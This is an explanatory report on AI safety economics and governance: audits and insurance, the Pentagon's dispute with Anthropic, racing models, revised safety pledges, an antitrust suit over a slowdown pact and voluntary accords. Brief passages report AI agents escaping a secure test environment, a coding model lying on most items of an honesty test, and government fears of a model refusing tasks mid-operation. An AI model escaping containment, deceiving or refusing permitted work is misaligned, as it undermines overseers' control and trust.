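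Real contracts can resemble either model. A business that tests a finished AI system before agreeing on a price is closer to Tsoy's model. A business that commits for years to whatever the developer releases next is closer to the model by Laufer and colleagues, and it could protect itself by insisting on a right to leave if a new release does worse on agreed tests.

### Putting a price on unseen safety

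Both models assume that a business knows how safe the developer's AI is, but much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine this evidence and publish their conclusions. The auditors would study the whole company, including how it uses models internally and protects against theft, which customers can't check themselves.

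The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more confidential information and a view of the whole company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the developer.

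Insurers could base premiums partly on auditors' findings, which would give buyers a financial reason to choose audited models even if they don't understand the audits. Suppose an insurer expects a hospital's chatbot to cause $1 million a year in claims if it runs on an unaudited model, but $600,000 if it runs on an audited one. If premiums reflect that difference, the hospital can pay up to $400,000 a year more for the audited model without increasing its total costs.

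This works only if audits predict claims, and insurers have few years of data to check. A premium also reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. An insurer with a $50 million limit on a policy pays the same whether an accident does $50 million or $50 billion of damage, so insurance gives developers little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

Some insurers already cover AI failures. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Other insurers are withdrawing, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A business may therefore have to buy separate cover, which at least makes the risk visible in its budget. Brundage and colleagues want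 governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly and to require companies that supply governments with AI to have explicit cover. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more businesses bought such insurance.

AI companies can also obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as Anthropic did in January 2025. Certification shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

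Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. This requirement could create demand for safety before governments pass any general law, but they can also use their purchasing power to remove a developer's limits.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack targets by itself. Both bans had always been in its terms for the Pentagon.

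Anthropic argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without human control. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept within three days. That designation lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

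Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws.

### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the limits.

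The government also feared that Claude might refuse a task mid-operation. It pointed to past refusals, including those involving the CDC, and to an Anthropic executive who had asked about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael added in November 2026 that the Pentagon's contractors include weapons developers, who need tools they can use for that work.

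Anthropic replied that it couldn't alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had it, and that the Pentagon could test each model first. The two limits were contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei had confirmed that he had no objection to the operation and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic was a security threat. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. But a military that needs certainty still has a good reason to buy from a supplier with fewer conditions. Whether it may also stop its contractors from using Claude is a harder question.

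### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law at issue | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
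| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider bans | The designation stands |

The California judge, Rita Lin, relied partly on what Michael had written. In his memo justifying the designation, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but two days later he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

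In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept the contract term, rather than because of its advocacy. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" the product, even without bad intent. On that reading, the government could also designate a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

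The DC Circuit's decision to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk matters for every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor could now face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

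On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

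### What the refusal cost

Losing the Pentagon agreement alone would have cost Anthropic up to $100 million a year, about 2% of its 2025 revenue. But the government can also influence what other companies buy, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One partner had already switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

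The California ruling removed the broadest bans, but contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. National Law Review notes that some may drop Claude altogether because it is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, accounting software that runs on it.

Anthropic survived the penalty comfortably. It went public in November with the designation still in force, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Government agencies also still wanted its technology, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws.

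Rival developers could still reasonably conclude that a public limit on military use is expensive. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban and tightened it only after protests. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had a sought-after model and many other customers. A developer that got most of its revenue from the Pentagon would have found it much harder to keep the same limits.

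## How competition weakens voluntary limits

A company that keeps a costly limit risks losing business to a less strict rival, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon. A simple game-theory model shows when that risk is likely to make a company drop the limit.

### The game of restraint

Suppose companies A and B each decide, for every new generation of models, whether to delay release until outside testers finish. The table shows invented profits from one generation, in billions of dollars, with A's listed first.

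| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Companies A and B each earn 6 if both wait and 3 if both rush, perhaps because accidents put customers off AI altogether. But A earns more by rushing whatever B does: 8 instead of 6 if B waits, and 3 instead of 1 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both rush and earn 3.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose the companies expect to keep making this choice indefinitely, and each will rush forever once the other does. A company that rushes first earns 8 once and 3 from then on, instead of 6 every time. If δ is the value today of a dollar from the next generation, waiting pays when

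6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ 0.4. A company with a long future meets that condition easily. One that thinks the next model will decide who wins the AI race may not.

The threat also depends on how soon B notices that A has skipped the tests. If B takes *n* generations, waiting is better for A only when δⁿ ≥ 0.4. B therefore has four generations to notice when δ is 0.8 and one when δ is 0.5.

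Now suppose company C enters and always rushes. It takes customers from A and B, and its accidents hurt everyone. A and B might then earn 1 each if they both wait and 2 each if they both rush, so they would drop the limit even if they trusted each other completely.

Real companies may not face a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is dangerous enough, A might expect only 5 from rushing while B waits, because a disaster would wipe out A's profits too. A would then prefer to wait if B does, and each company needs only assurance that the other will wait. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this distinction in *Racing to Ruin* and quote two chief executives who seem to see their situation this way. Asked in January 2026 if he would support a pause that all his rivals joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable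 agreement would be very hard to get.

### Promises that changed

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development and release only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. It also said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The original promise was not absolute, since Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments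 if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Such pressure is a serious problem with strict promises, but Anthropic could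 also have dealt with it by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up what made its Responsible Scaling Policy worth having. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of hard barriers to release. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years. That charge applies less to Anthropic than to its rivals, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But Gallagher points out that the document Anthropic wrote to comply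 with SB 53 is much thinner than its voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

The new wording also does little to encourage restraint in others. In the repeated game, A waits as long as B waits. Under the clause about a significant lead, Anthropic instead delays as long as it is ahead, so a rival that catches up ends the delay whether it is careful or reckless.

OpenAI had added its own exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

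This exception depends on how rivals behave, so it is closer to the strategy that works in the repeated game. OpenAI presumably reasons that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But one reckless company is enough to trigger the exception, even if every other developer is careful, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

### Disputes over whether companies kept their word

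In 2025, AI companies published some system cards late and others not at all. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, has since found cases in which companies arguably broke rules they had published. Gallagher describes three of them.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was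 not ambiguous.

On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then added that Google had run more tests, which raised no safety objection to the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days afterwards with a separate model card, which suggests that Deep Think users had already been using the new model.

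xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a bigger danger with a model that acts by itself, as coding models do. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

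Nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle any of these disputes before the models went on sale. The cases don't prove that competition was the cause. Anthropic named its rivals as a reason for changing its policy, but OpenAI, Google and xAI all maintained they had followed their own rules. Either a rushed launch or careless drafting would explain their conduct.

### Limits that held

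A group that looks for broken promises will mostly find broken promises, so the ones that companies kept need counting too.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Even thezvi, who is very critical of Anthropic's revision of its policy, credits the company with adopting the stronger protections that the old policy required at this level of danger.

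Anthropic also tightened some rules when it loosened its promise to pause. It said outside experts without major conflicts of interest would review its Risk Reports, and it began publishing a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to develop an automated method that could find ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026.

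All of these measures let Anthropic keep selling its models. Safeguards that make a release defensible add expense, but keeping a promise not to release a model means giving up all of its sales, and Anthropic weakened a promise of that kind. Its refusal to drop its two limits on military use was an exception, because Anthropic gave up a large customer.

Another exception came at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had argued against this sort of unilateral restraint in February. The pause is too recent to show much, because it puts Anthropic at little disadvantage until rivals release something better. A pause on general release also needn't stop Anthropic from training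 new models or using them internally.

### How much of the race is competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

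| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that is best for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

To explain the gap, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. With *N* labs, the answer for a racing lab is

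*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is what waiting a month costs because later profits are worth less, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning.

Under a common rule, the cut in danger needed to justify a month's delay depends only on *r*, which is 0.25% a month. A lab deciding for itself counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, which triples the required cut to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the danger by about 8.3%, 33 times the cut required under a common rule.

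The danger has two causes in this model: labs compete for a prize that depends on speed, and each lab doesn't count all the danger it creates. The share attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stops depending on speed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

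Restraint by one of the three labs achieves fairly little here. If one lab alone limits its research to the share of computing power set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies accept safety audits but no limit on speed. The accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits might still push labs to do more safety work. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 21 percentage points to about 54%, although the labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%.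 That would still be a very good result for a voluntary agreement.

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that choice. The direction of the results is more believable than their size.

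The pessimism about voluntary pledges also comes from the model's assumption that each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout. Labs therefore cannot punish a rival for speeding up, whereas in the repeated game the threat of punishment sustains restraint.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

A second model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), restores that threat by letting two companies change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible pace of AI development. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

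In the model, the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by a single number called the effective hazard. Let α be how fast a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β how fast they shrink as its rival's capability grows.

| Effective hazard | What self-interested companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
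| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

With *g* at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both companies would prefer pacing. If the leader slows down and its rival does not, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing straight away, and that loss is enough to keep it racing. Faster safety research reduces the danger directly and also makes pacing easier to sustain, because it lowers both limits.

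In this version, the companies can see each other's progress. In another, a new model stays hidden inside the company for some time before release. A company that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay before release is short enough.

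How short the delay must be depends heavily on the danger. Under the formula, again with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing survives a delay about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Companies that think the risk is modest therefore need to see much more of each other's work before they can trust one another.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which would make them useful even if they never find a dangerous model. Publishing a system card at release doesn't help in the same way, because by then the company has had its head start. The White House Accord's audits might help, but Gan notes that companies don't have to publish the results.

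More visibility isn't always better, however. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens. If trust is very low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait to see the other stop. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile again only when detection is even faster.

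### Agreeing to slow down

The obvious way to relieve this competitive pressure is for the companies to agree on limits together. In July 2026, employees of several leading developers, some of them senior, signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Amodei's essay of 12 September called for "industry-wide coordination" on limits to the rate of progress, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call that day.

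American law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and that can include agreeing to make their products worse or improve them more slowly. A good motive may not be a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price because it thought cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, rejecting the argument that competition itself was the danger.

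Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

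On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Grok's developer) in the federal court for Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

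The plaintiffs' claim for damages is unusual because no price has gone up. They argue that a subscription buys ongoing improvements as well as today's model, so a subscriber who pays the same fee for slower progress is overpaying. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge" (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They concede that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected any product, but say it has already changed what the companies have reason to invest in and release.

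Damages could be large, because people harmed by Sherman Act violations can recover three times their losses. If a court found that ten million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million.

The plaintiffs object to AI companies deciding together that "competition is too dangerous", a phrase CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes from the complaint. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't argue that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety.

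Wanting public control over such a decision is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow down could also use the agreement to protect their profits or shut out newcomers. But the alternative the plaintiffs accept, in which each company restrains itself separately, fails in the game and achieves only about a quarter of the benefit in Gan's model.

The companies can reply that several executives did not form a contract by agreeing with an essay, and that nobody has yet promised a particular speed. They may also find shared safety standards easier to defend than a shared limit on progress. Gan argues for treating rules about research speed differently from price agreements, and notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting. No court has ruled on either point in this case. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October,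 and the first case conference is on 23 December.

A waiver from Washington looked unlikely in September. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The complaint was reasonable, because Chinese developers outside an American agreement would be in the position of company C. The White House Accord later that month brought the president and the companies together, but it didn't limit speed, and its signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns of their own.

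Companies can still ask for a law that slows all of them, and the plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four AI developers do not oppose that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Companies have also been slowing down separately. In late September, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. Anthropic plans to release a policy framework by 15 January 2027 on how quickly AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If that framework again makes restraint depend on having a lead, rivals will have no more reason to match that restraint than they do now.

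## What makes a voluntary practice last

A company is more likely to keep up a costly safety practice if someone can find out that it has stopped and punish it. Promises, codes, audits, lawsuits and statutes differ in who finds out, who can punish the company and how much it could lose.

| What holds the company to the practice | Who detects a breach | Who punishes it | What it costs the company |
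|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Journalists, researchers, former staff | Nobody in particular | Bad headlines, perhaps some recruits |
| Signed code | The same people, plus rival signatories | The organiser, if it can name or expel members | Embarrassment or lost membership |
| Outside checking | An auditor with access to internal records | Directors, insurers or customers who act on the findings | Worse contracts or higher premiums |
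| Liability for broken promises | Consumer-protection agencies, injured people and their lawyers | Courts | Damages, fines, court orders |
| Statute | A public authority, with help from required reports and whistleblowers | The authority or a court | Fines, and in some industries the right to operate |

A company can easily escape its own public promise by rewriting it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A signed code is a little harder to escape, since no signatory can change the text alone and each has rivals with a reason to point out its lapses. But usually nobody has the authority to rule that a company has broken the code.

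An auditor can read records that journalists never see, so a company can't hide a skipped test by keeping quiet about it. But the auditor can't punish anyone, so the findings matter only if somebody who reads them withholds something the company wants, such as a contract or an insurance policy.

Liability for broken promises lets courts enforce a voluntary practice. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The penalty was serious but came eight years after the first complaint. This liability also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can't be penalized for lying about tests it never described.

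Companies cannot escape a statute that way, because it applies to them whether or not they promised anything. This usually makes a statute the strongest of the five, although a private scheme with strict checks can achieve more than an unenforced law.

### Three agreements with governments

Governments have persuaded AI companies to sign three sets of safety commitments since 2023.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul summit, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
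|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI |
| Main terms | Test models before release, protect them against theft, label AI-generated content, share information about risks | Publish a framework for measuring severe risks, and don't develop or deploy a model if they remain too high | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee |
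| Checking | None | None, though outsiders can read the frameworks | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

The companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 included Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* noted that the companies might already be following most of the terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting models against theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have excellent security that they don't describe in public, but outsiders can't tell them from companies that have none.

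At Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework by a deadline, which was easy to check. They also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not "sufficiently" reduce, as the British technology secretary described in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. It is hard to show that a company has broken this second promise, because each company decides for itself what is sufficient.

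President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have the board committee meet (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

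### The case for and against the Accord

The Accord's main advance is the external auditor, since neither earlier agreement gave anyone the continuing job of checking the company's controls. The Accord also marked a change in the government's attitude. Eastland recalled in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". While that view prevailed, developers that wanted outside assessors had little hope of official support.

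The board committee could be useful because directors who have received an auditor's written warning will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the risk. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, have a legal duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

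The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Shared standards would make their test results easier to compare and give auditors something definite to check. Hiring an auditor is visible and has a deadline, so the public will know within weeks whether the companies have done it.

However, much of the Accord repeats what the companies already did or had promised. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to independent evaluators earlier that month. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the text sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The Accord has December deadlines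 but none for when the auditors must finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could hire an auditor on time and release several models before the first report.

Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect how accurate the audit is. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report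 that emissions were within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The Accord leaves AI companies in the same position as factories in the ordinary system. Brundage and colleagues propose remedies including standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a supervisor for the auditors. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the AI system changes, which is a good reason to set dates for the audits as well as for hiring the auditors.

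### Europe's code has a law behind it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it describes one way to meet legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A company that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

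Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, arrange independent evaluation in most cases, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the EU's AI Act, but the company must still comply with the Act.

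Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. At OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, a 3% fine would be about $1.5 billion. Nobody yet knows how willing the Commission will be to use these powers. Most of the reports are confidential, so the public depends on the Commission's officials to read them carefully.

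### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have much longer records of policing themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared for their industry's reputation, and in 1989 their trade association began Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But members assessed their own progress, and in its early years the programme had no outside inspection and no explicit penalty for falling short.

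Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared factories with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence indicated that they improved more slowly.

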